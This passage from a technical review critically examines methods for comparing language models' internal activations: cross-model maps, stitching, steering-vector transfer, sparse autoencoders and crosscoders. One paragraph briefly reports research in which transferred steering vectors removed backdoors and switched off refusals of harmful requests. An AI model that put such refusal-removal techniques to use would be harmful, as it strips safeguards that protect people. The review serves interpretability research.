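Gorbett and Jana conclude that transfer works better from strong models to weak ones because the source's capacity limits performance. That is nearly inevitable when the target contributes only its output layer. No pair's accuracy fell more than 14 points below the source's own. Choosing among four letters also requires the map to preserve very little of the activation, and with 100 questions the standard error is about five points. In another experiment with the same setup, Llama's accuracy through Qwen's output layer was 58 per cent instead of 48.

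Writing full answers is harder, because every wrong token becomes part of the input for the next token. Two language models rated the answers to 100 Alpaca instructions on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Source | Target | Tokens that match exactly | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 4.68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | 92.5% | 4.47 |
| Mistral-Nemo | Qwen2.5 14B | 67.2% | 4.13 |
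| Qwen2.5 14B | Mistral-Nemo | 67.2% | 1.86 |
| Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | 22.7% | 1.68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B | 100% | 1.83 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Llama 3 8B | 92.5% | 1.18 |

Larger models on their own scored about 6.5 to 7.1. The best pairs wrote readable answers with lapses. For example, Llama 3 8B, using Qwen2.5 14B's output layer, began a sensible answer about dogs' sense of smell, then got stuck repeating "highly specialized". Human ratings from 1 to 5 averaged 3.0 for good pairs, 1.1 for poor pairs and 4.5 for strong single models.

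Across 23 pairs of larger models, the share of exactly matching tokens had a correlation of 0.90 with the rating. But these pairs draw on the same few model families, and matching tokens don't guarantee success. Mistral-Nemo and Qwen2.5 14B have the same match rate in both directions, but the ratings for the two directions are very different. The mapping that fails goes from the larger model to the smaller one, which doesn't fit the capacity explanation. The failure of Qwen2.5 0.5B doesn't fit it either, since that model's answers scored 4.00 with its own output layer.

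The fitting method may account for part of the tokenizer effect. Gorbett and Jana paired each target token with the first source token that ends at the same character or later. If the target splits "unhappiness" after "un" and the source splits it after "unhapp", the target's activation is used to predict "happiness" and the source's to predict "iness". The map is then fitted to pairs of activations that predict different next tokens. Fitting it only on positions where both tokens end at the same character would show how much of the effect comes from this mismatch.

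They also report that maps between Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B had 0 per cent accuracy at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth, and they conclude that compatibility arises only in the last layer or two. But they appear to have skipped the target's remaining layers and sent the translated activations to its output layer. The target's own activations from those depths might also produce nonsense if treated this way, and the paper doesn't report that control.

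In a separate experiment, Gorbett and Jana tested whether a map works on texts unlike those used to fit it. They trained a classifier on the output of one text embedding model and gave it translated vectors from another. With maps fitted on the task's own texts, accuracy on sorting encyclopedia entries into categories was close to 99 per cent. With maps fitted on Wikipedia text and film reviews, accuracy fell to between 53.5 and 79.6 per cent, and adding 128 examples from the task raised it to at least 94 per cent. The loss of 20 to 46 points suggests that the choice of fitting texts matters a great deal, although Gorbett and Jana describe the relationship between models as largely task-independent.

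### Model stitching and its asymmetry

A fair test of middle layers has to run the translated activation through the rest of the target model. Researchers call this stitching. They run the first $\ell$ layers of model $f$, apply a map $\varphi$, and continue with the layers of model $g$ after layer $m$:

$$g_{>m}\big(\varphi(f_{\le \ell}(x))\big).$$

The stitching penalty is the resulting increase in loss. Unlike CKA, it can differ between the two directions.

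Brown and colleagues found such an asymmetry between small transformers (three or four layers and at most 13 million parameters) that use different nonlinear functions in their feed-forward layers. GeLU, a standard choice, is roughly $x\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7x)$. SoLU is $x\cdot\mathrm{softmax}(x)$, which amplifies the largest values and shrinks the rest. Its designers intended it to make individual neurons easier to interpret. For each stitch, Brown and colleagues trained an affine map with a normalisation step to minimise the combined model's prediction loss on text from the Pile.

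Feeding SoLU activations into a GeLU model had a higher penalty than the reverse at every layer. Brown and colleagues suggest that GeLU activations contain more information useful for prediction. As a baseline, they stitched each model to itself. A perfect map here would copy the activations and have no penalty. The SoLU model had the lower penalty in this test, so its layers may be easier to stitch, which could explain the asymmetry without any difference in information. Stitching the two models together in either direction had a higher penalty than stitching the GeLU model to itself. This suggests that the models differ, but doesn't show which has more useful information in its activations.

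Training the map on prediction loss can also overstate how similar two models are. *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Balogh and Jelasity showing that such maps can produce activations unlike the receiving model's usual ones, and so make distant layers look similar. It also cites Smith and colleagues, who stitched models for unrelated tasks, such as recognising images and recognising birdsong, and still got good performance. A low stitching penalty therefore doesn't prove that two models represent the same information, and it is safer to fit the map to match activations directly.

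### Joining RWKV and Pythia

Kotama and colleagues used that approach to join two models with different architectures. RWKV-4-Raven 7B is a recurrent model that updates a fixed-size state at each token, and Tulu-Pythia 6.9B is an instruction-tuned transformer. Conditions were favourable because both models have 32 layers, activations with 4,096 coordinates and the same tokenizer, and their original versions were trained on the Pile.

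An adapter encodes each model's activations into a shared space and decodes them for either model. It learns to reconstruct each model's own activations and to produce similar codes for the same token in both models. One adapter serves all 32 layers. Because the adapter includes nonlinear steps, Kotama and colleagues also fitted affine maps for comparison.

On new Alpaca text, the adapter's average $R^2$ was 0.559 from RWKV to Pythia and 0.590 from Pythia to RWKV. Passing a model's activations through the shared space and back to the same model gave only about 0.70, so a large part of the loss occurs even without changing models. With shuffled tokens, $R^2$ between models fell to about −0.6. On five layers, affine maps came fairly close to the adapter, scoring 0.487 and 0.535 compared with its 0.558 and 0.576.

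A constant offset also inflated similarity in the shared space. It accounted for 65 per cent of the codes' squared length and raised the correlation between the two models' codes from 0.901 to 0.965, although it carries no information about individual tokens.

$R^2$ can be badly misleading when it is computed on the tokens used to fit the map. In an earlier step of the analysis, Kotama and colleagues computed it this way for every pair of layers, using raw activations from 22,400 tokens. It was between 0.62 and 0.94 for all pairs, and hardly higher for layers at the same depth than for others. Overfitting alone would give an $R^2$ of only about 0.18 for unrelated activations. Massive activations in Pythia are a likely cause of the remaining $R^2$, because the data include 200 first tokens and a map could score well mainly by distinguishing them from other tokens. Massive activations could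 also explain why the average CKA was at most 0.05, and why most RWKV layers were most similar to Pythia's first or last layer, where these activations are usually absent.

The stitched models answered multiple-choice science questions, for which guessing gives about 25 per cent.

| Model | ARC-Easy, adapter | ARC-Easy, affine map | SciQ, adapter | SciQ, affine map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers of Pythia, then 27 of RWKV | 62.2% | 60.2% | 69.2% | 69.6% |
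| 17 layers of Pythia, then 15 of RWKV | 57.5% | 57.5% | 68.0% | 69.6% |
| 5 layers of RWKV, then 27 of Pythia | 59.6% | 41.9% | 70.9% | 47.5% |
| 17 layers of RWKV, then 15 of Pythia | 48.6% | 34.8% | 54.5% | 35.9% |

On their own, RWKV scored 61.8 per cent on ARC-Easy and 67.0 per cent on SciQ, and Pythia scored 65.3 and 81.0 per cent. No stitched model matched Pythia. But stopping Pythia after five layers and reading out its answer gave only 26.8 and 30.5 per cent, so the RWKV layers were able to use Pythia's activations. The results are clear evidence that middle layers can be compatible, contrary to Gorbett and Jana's conclusion.

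Affine maps worked about as well as the adapter when mapping from Pythia to RWKV, but much worse when mapping from RWKV to Pythia. One possible reason is that Pythia's later layers depend on massive activations at particular tokens, which an affine map reproduces poorly, whereas RWKV has no attention sinks. Leaving Pythia's own first-token activation in place would test this. The affine maps had similar $R^2$ scores in both directions, so $R^2$ did not reveal the problem.

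The adapter did much worse on Wikipedia text than on Alpaca. With five layers of Pythia followed by RWKV, perplexity was 3.85 on Alpaca, close to RWKV's own 3.42, but 45.0 on Wikipedia text, where RWKV scored 11.3. An affine map fitted on Wikipedia text reduced the 45.0 to 21.7. Much of the failure therefore came from the adapter's narrow training data, although 21.7 is still nearly twice RWKV's perplexity.

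Kotama and colleagues also discuss a negative result from Zhang and Xin (2026) for two small Pythia models. A linear map reached an $R^2$ of 0.883 on normalised activations, but replacing the receiving model's activations with translated ones lowered its performance on multi-step reasoning questions, so a map can predict most of the variance and still lose information that the next layers use.

### Transferring steering vectors and single activations

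Steering is less demanding than replacing a whole activation. A steering vector $v$ is a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations, for example by making it refuse more requests. Under an affine map,

$$(x+\alpha v)W+b=(xW+b)+\alpha\,vW,$$

so the translated steering vector is simply $vW$, and the offset $b$ has no effect. The receiving model keeps its own activations, and only one direction has to survive translation.

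Oozeer and colleagues (2025) tested whether interventions transfer between models in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, mostly using smaller and larger models from one series. According to Kotama and colleagues' summary, they used translated vectors to remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour, and to switch off refusals of harmful requests. They checked their maps by replacing one layer's activations with translated ones and generating text, and used affine maps as a baseline for more flexible maps. Success within a series is weaker evidence for transfer between families, because related models may share training data or even starting weights.

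*PRISM* (2026) describes a way to fit such maps with less data. It reduces each model's activations to their $k$ directions of greatest variance and fits a ridge regression between the reduced activations, using only harmless inputs. With $k=100$, the regression has 10,000 coefficients instead of millions. However, the map discards steering vectors outside the retained directions, and behaviour can depend on directions with little variance.

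Any steering result needs a random vector of the same length as a control, because a large enough push in any direction changes the output. It also needs a vector computed in the receiving model itself, to show how large an effect is possible. Zhou and colleagues included both kinds of control when they moved activations for country names between monolingual models.

In August 2026, Cárdenas Piepereit tested a transfer in which one activation represented a whole question. He trained a small nonlinear network to translate middle-layer activations from one model to another. In three pairs of decoder-only models, the translated activations for 20 new questions were closest to the target model's own activation for the same question 45 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance and 5 to 15 per cent with untrained networks. Translation from Qwen2-0.5B to the encoder of FLAN-T5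 did no better than chance.

He then inserted the translated activation at the last token of the prompt "Answer:" and had the target model generate 25 tokens. He counted the transfer as successful if the activation of the generated text was closest to that of the original question. As a control, he inserted the translated activation of a different question.

| Source and target | Correct question inserted | Different question inserted |
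|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 3.3% |

The one positive result is fragile. It has a p-value of 0.047 after correction for multiple tests and rests on seven successes in 30 trials. The trials used each of ten questions three times, so the successes may come from only a few questions. The texts were also only loosely related to the questions. For example, given a question about how many wheels a bicycle has, Phi-3-mini wrote about animals' legs.

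The failures with Mistral are hard to interpret because the paper reports no trials with Mistral's own activations. If inserting Mistral's own activation for a question also had no effect, the problem would be the chosen layer or position rather than the translation.

### How much freedom the map needs

Some models can be stitched together without a map. Brown and colleagues did this with BERT models fine-tuned from the same pretrained checkpoint, passing activations from one model to another unchanged. Ten of the models had learnt to use syntax, and ten relied on word overlap. Stitching models from different groups barely reduced accuracy in the first three quarters of the layers, but reduced it significantly after that. Stitching models from the same group barely reduced accuracy at any depth.

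The strictest useful map between separately trained models pairs single coordinates. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared 12 models from six families on 627 sentences. For each coordinate of one model, they used part of the data to find the most strongly correlated coordinate of the other, then measured the correlation on new sentences. They left out first tokens and some final tokens because the extreme values of these tokens had inflated the scores. If coordinates were arbitrary, randomly rotating one model's activations would not affect the correlations.

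A random rotation lowered the average correlation between Pythia 160M and the other models only slightly, from 0.27 in the original coordinates to 0.25. The original coordinates scored higher in all 12 comparisons, including those with Mamba. Even a second Pythia trained with a different seed reached a correlation of only 0.30. When de Varda and colleagues searched for the best rotation instead of using a random one, the score on new sentences was much higher for every model. A few high-variance directions, which a random rotation spreads over every coordinate, probably account for much of the 0.25.

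A correlation of 0.27 means that the matched coordinate predicts only about 7 per cent of the variance, so pairing coordinates is useless for translation. Still, independent training runs favour some of the same axes. The advantage of the original coordinates grew during Pythia's training, from about 0.003 to 0.014 between runs with different seeds, with the largest increase after step 30,000. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that the Adam optimizer aligns features with coordinates. It's unclear from the average whether most coordinates match slightly better than chance or a few match very well.

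Within a family, a rotation may be enough to align the token embeddings. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* reports that models from the same family often place tokens at similar angles to one another, even when the models differ in width, and that steering vectors from one model can therefore be reused in another. Some tokens have neighbours that spread over few dimensions and often have related meanings, while other tokens have neighbours that spread over many. These differences are largely the same across models. A shared vocabulary also makes the map easy to fit, since every token supplies a matched pair of vectors without any text. However, shared starting weights could produce the same agreement, as with the small Llama models.

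Maps between families are usually either rotations or full linear maps. A linear map fits more closely on average, but when it is fitted by least squares, its outputs vary less than real activations. With an $R^2$ of 0.5, they have only half the variance, so the receiving model gets vectors that lie too close to the mean. A rotation preserves the spread but can't correct for directions that one model uses more than the other. Rotations did better than linear maps in Zhou and colleagues' sentence matching and nearly as well in Murphy and Brostow's steering experiment, so rotation alone captured most of the useful correspondence in those experiments.

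## Comparing models by their sparse features

A linear map can convert one model's activations into another's without showing which parts correspond. Bangachev and colleagues' explanation of neighbour agreement suggests a more detailed comparison. If an activation is a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the input, researchers could split both models' activations into these directions, called features, and check which ones the models share.

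### How superposition lowers CKA

A model of width 4,096 has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions, probably far fewer than the words, topics and styles it has to distinguish. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features' directions overlap (summarised in Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*). The overlap seldom causes much interference because few features are active at any one token.

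Superposition can give two models a low CKA even if they have exactly the same features. Write their activations for the same input as

$$x = \sum_i z_i\,a_i, \qquad y = \sum_i z_i\,b_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, which is the same in both models, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are its directions. If the activities are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then with unlimited inputs

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij}(a_i\cdot a_j)(b_i\cdot b_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}(a_i\cdot a_j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}(b_i\cdot b_j)^2}}.$$

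The models may have the same features but give them different strengths. Suppose both have the same 1,000 features, with perpendicular directions, and in each model ten features contribute 100 times as much variance as each of the others. If the two sets of ten don't overlap, CKA is 0.03.

The features may also overlap differently. If $m$ equally strong features point in random directions in $d$ dimensions, the overlap between two features in one model is unrelated to their overlap in the other. These terms cancel in the numerator but add up in the denominator, so

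$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{d}{d+m}.$$

Two models of width 4,096 that share all of their 32,768 features would score 0.11. The formula resembles the one for the chance value of ordinary CKA, with the number of features in place of the number of inputs, but neither debiasing nor more text would change this score.

Trained models probably don't arrange their features at random. Features for the months form a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, according to earlier findings cited by Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. Real models should therefore have a higher CKA than these examples, but a low CKA is still weak evidence that two models have different features.

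### Training a sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite one layer's activations. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, give the standard form:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list $f(x)$ with one entry per feature, often 8 to 64 times as many entries as $x$ has coordinates. The function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the entries that remain, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of feature $i$. Training minimises

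$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x)),$$

where $S$ penalises having many active features. A larger $\lambda$ gives sparser descriptions but less accurate reconstructions. TopK versions instead keep a fixed number of the largest entries at each token. Researchers usually work out what a feature represents by reading the texts on which it is most active.

This loss rewards short, accurate descriptions of activations. It doesn't require the language model to use the features in those descriptions, or a second SAE trained on the same activations to learn them.

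### Pairing features between models

Lan and colleagues asked whether two models arrange their features in similar ways. They compared the decoder directions of two SAEs, so each row of their matrices represents a feature rather than a text. Feature 12 of one SAE has no natural partner in another, so they first had to pair the features:

1. They ran the same text, usually 22,500 to 30,000 tokens, through both models and recorded the activity of every feature.
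2. They paired each feature in one SAE with the feature in the other whose activity had the highest correlation with its own.
3. They dropped pairs with a correlation below 0.1, features that responded strongly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs with no word in common among their five most activating tokens.
4. They dropped pairs in which several features had the same partner.

This typically left about 20 per cent of the pairs. They then compared the paired directions with SVCCA and with RSA on Euclidean distances, and repeated the comparison with randomly shuffled pairs.

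The scores were highest between middle layers. For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70 (0.009 after shuffling) and RSA was 0.195 (almost zero after shuffling). The first layer never scored significantly above chance. Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B reached an SVCCA of only 0.30 at layer 25, even though the filters kept just 7 per cent of the features. The two Llama SAEs had different designs and sizes, which may partly explain the lower score.

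Pairing features by activity requires both models to process the same tokens, so the two models in each pair came from the same developer and shared a tokenizer. The results are therefore evidence that feature geometry is similar within families such as Gemma or Pythia, but they provide little evidence about similarity between families.

Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features that respond to related words. The table gives their results for layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, with a calculated value for comparison.

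| Concept group | Feature pairs | RSA | SVCCA | SVCCA, shuffled | Expected correlation of two unrelated lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

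The calculated value is $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, the average size of the correlation between two unrelated lists of $n$ numbers. It matches the shuffled SVCCA scores to within 0.01. SVCCA normally averages correlations over many directions, but keeping even two per model would raise the shuffled scores by about 40 per cent. The published calculation therefore appears to have kept only one direction from each model. If so, an SVCCA of 0.70 means that paired features line up fairly well along the strongest direction of each decoder, which is a much weaker result than a match between whole feature spaces.

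RSA uses the distances between all pairs of features and is the better measure here. Its scores were clearly above chance but mostly low. The highest score for any concept group was 0.76, for 32 features that respond to names of months. There are only twelve months, so some of this agreement may come from several features for the same month being close together in both models. The emotion group has a similar problem, since its 24 features cover only 13 different words.

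### How far the filters select for agreement

The filters don't use the decoder directions, so they don't guarantee a high score, but they keep the features most likely to agree, because both features in each remaining pair respond to at least one of the same words. In the Pythia comparison above, 4,796 of 32,768 features remained after filtering. The shuffled baseline uses only these features, so it tests whether the pairing matters among them, not whether the two dictionaries as a whole are similar.

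The filters also had large effects on some scores. For layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m, SVCCA rose from 0.03 to 0.35 when Lan and colleagues dropped features with shared partners. For two SAEs trained on the same small model of children's stories, it rose from 0.73 to 0.94 when they dropped features for full stops and padding. Dropping features for seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73, so the effect does seem specific to punctuation. Lan and colleagues suggest that a feature active at an exclamation mark may represent anything in the sentence before it, which makes such features hard to pair. If SVCCA used only one direction, a few features with unusual decoder directions could also have caused these jumps.

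The pairing is noisy. The Pythia-70m SAEs allow 16 active features per token, so in 30,000 tokens the average feature is active only about 15 times. With up to 32,768 candidates, some of the best correlations will depend on one or two tokens.

For the concept groups, comparing with shuffled pairs again shows only that the pairing matters. Lan and colleagues point out that they didn't compare the groups with random sets of equally well-correlated pairs. Without that control, it's unclear whether emotion features agree more than other features that are active together.

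Another control used SAEs trained on a Pythia-70m with random weights. Their features had very low similarity to those of the trained model, and only about 1 per cent of pairs passed the filters. This shows that training changes the features, but the control doesn't test whether two untrained models would match each other by responding to the same words, as may have happened in Usama and Chang's study of reasoning problems.

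*Towards Universality* (2024) compared SAE features from a transformer and from Mamba by correlating their activity, and reported that most features had a similar counterpart in the other model. This is consistent with the overlap between Pythia's and Mamba's nearest neighbours, but pairing features by activity can also match ones that merely respond to the same word.

### Features that depend on the dictionary

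An unmatched feature may come from the SAE rather than the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reports results for SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights. On a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30 per cent of them. Two identical language models could therefore appear to have mostly different features if their SAEs started from different random weights.

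Lan and colleagues found a similar limit. After training on 100 million tokens, two SAEs with different seeds had an average SVCCA of only 0.376 at the same layer of Pythia-70m. A score between two models is hard to interpret without this kind of same-model comparison, which shows how much disagreement the SAEs themselves introduce. That amount may depend on the SAE's design. An EleutherAI blog post cites work in which SAEs with a penalty on total activity were quite stable across seeds, and other work suggesting that TopK SAEs learn less consistent features.

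SAEs also divide concepts at different levels of detail. One SAE might have a single feature for months and another might have twelve. One-to-one matching would then discard most of the twelve, even if the models represent months identically.

Matching also misses any feature that neither SAE has learnt. The SAEs that Lan and colleagues trained on Pythia-70m explained 70 to 82 per cent of the variance in its activations. The unexplained variance could contain features that the models share or features that distinguish them, and the comparison would miss both. A feature that only one SAE has learnt will look exclusive to that SAE's model, even if both models have it.

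### Dictionaries made of examples

Leask and colleagues build each dictionary from real activations, which avoids the need to pair features. Their method, ITDA, goes through a text and tries to reconstruct each activation from the dictionary so far. It picks the entry that best matches the activation, subtracts that entry's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder for a fixed number of steps. If the squared error is still above a threshold, the activation becomes a new entry, labeled with the text and token it came from.

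These labels mean the same thing in every model that reads the same tokens, so a researcher can compare two models by the Jaccard similarity of their label sets. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change which activations enter the dictionary, because every step depends only on inner products.

Leask and colleagues report that this measure outperformed CKA and SVCCA on a layer-matching test from Kornblith and colleagues. Building a dictionary takes about 1 per cent of the time needed to train an SAE, which made dictionaries practical for Llama 3.1 70B and 405B. Compared with SAEs, predictions from the reconstructed activations were about as good or slightly worse on Pythia models, and substantially worse on Gemma 2.

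The measure has a different source of false disagreement. If two models both need an entry for "dog", one might exceed the error threshold at the word's first occurrence and the other only at its second. The two entries serve the same purpose but count as a mismatch because their labels differ. Each choice also affects which later activations the dictionary can reconstruct. Because these effects can lower the score even when the models are similar, a high score is more informative than a low one.

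### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder learns a single set of features for both models. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it to follow features across the layers of one model, then applied it to pairs of models. For models $A$ and $B$ with activations $x^A$ and $x^B$ on the same token, it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^A_{\text{enc}}x^A + W^B_{\text{enc}}x^B + b\big)$$

and uses a separate decoder to rebuild each model's activation from $f$. (ReLU sets negative values to zero.) The loss is

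$$\sum_{M\in\{A,B\}}\lVert x^M-\hat x^M\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\big(\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert\big),$$

where $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are the directions of feature $i$ in the two decoders. The crosscoder learns the correspondence during training, so there is no need to pair features afterwards. The two directions can be completely different, because a shared feature only has to be active on the same inputs in both models.

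Each direction's length adds to the penalty, so a feature that helps reconstruct only model $A$ will tend to have $\lVert d_i^B\rVert$ near zero. Comparing the two lengths therefore separates shared features from those specific to one model.

However, the penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive. If a feature adds a vector of length $t$ to a model's activation, the crosscoder minimises the loss by adding one of length $t-\lambda/2$, or nothing if $t$ is below $\lambda/2$. A feature that is strong in one model and weak in the other can therefore disappear from the second model's decoder. Before calling a feature exclusive, a researcher should check whether its direction also appears in the other model's activations.

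Lindsey and colleagues call their comparisons of models very preliminary and say that the method produces many features they don't understand. The results within one model are more developed. In an 18-layer model, the directions of most features were more stable from layer to layer than expected by chance, but still drifted substantially. Matching features by direction alone could therefore miss corresponding features even in neighbouring layers.

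### Matching directions that should not match

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested whether an SAE trained on one run of a model works on another run with a different random seed. The experiment, which he also described in the LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal*, used nine runs of Pythia-70m, with a separate SAE for each run at seven points in the residual stream.

One run's SAE usually reconstructed another run's activations poorly, even though the SAEs' decoder directions appeared to match. For more than 99 per cent of features in the intermediate layers, the closest direction in another run's SAE had a cosine above 0.5, and the average was 0.91 to 0.93. When McCann applied one run's SAE to another run's activations, the share of variance explained was between −2.11 and 0.75. It was negative in most layers, which is worse than always predicting the mean. Rotating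 the activations by the best Procrustes fit before applying the SAE raised the share to between 0.85 and 0.99.

McCann concludes that the features are universal up to a rotation, and that high cosines between decoders hide a mismatch between encoders. He also reports that the fitted rotations are statistically indistinguishable from random ones, which makes the high cosines very hard to explain. If a random rotation separates two runs' activations, it should also separate the directions of their features. In 512 dimensions, the closest of 4,096 random directions to a given direction has an average cosine with it of only about 0.16, so directions that the SAEs had learnt from the two runs could not reach 0.91.

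A likely explanation is that the SAEs shared their starting weights. If every SAE began with the same random decoder and training moved each direction only a little, their directions would still match, whatever the runs had learnt. An average cosine of 0.92 would require each direction to keep a cosine of about 0.96 with its starting value. McCann doesn't report how he initialised the SAEs, so this is an inference. He could test it by comparing each decoder with its starting weights, or by retraining the SAEs from different ones.

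The post's criticism of studies that rely on cosines between decoders does not apply to the results of Lan and colleagues, whom it cites as an example. They paired features by activity and used measures unaffected by rotation.

Good reconstruction after rotation is also weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. In a smaller model trained on bracket sequences, the SAE explained 98 to 99 per cent of the variance in the rotated activations of other runs, but it also explained 94 to 98 per cent in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A rotation that only aligned the directions of greatest variance could therefore produce most of the recovery. Anisotropy may partly explain the initial failure, since each run's activations have their own offset and the SAE's biases fit only one run. Correcting the mean without rotating would show how much of the failure comes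 from these offsets.

The activity of individual features is a better test. McCann ran the same text through two runs of Pythia-70m, encoded both with one SAE, and correlated each feature's activity across the runs. The average correlation was at most 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. After rotation, 15 to 51 per cent of features had a correlation above 0.5. A rotation therefore recovers a real correspondence between runs, but the correspondence is only partial for many features.

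The same method can compare checkpoints from one training run. McCann tested this at layer 3 of a Pythia-70m run, using the checkpoints at steps 3,000 and 143,000. An SAE explained 0.91 of the variance at the checkpoint it was trained on. When he applied an SAE to the other checkpoint, the fraction of variance explained was −0.86 without a rotation and 0.73 with one. Feature directions therefore seem to move a long way during the run, but McCann treats this result cautiously because it comes from one layer and one pair of checkpoints.
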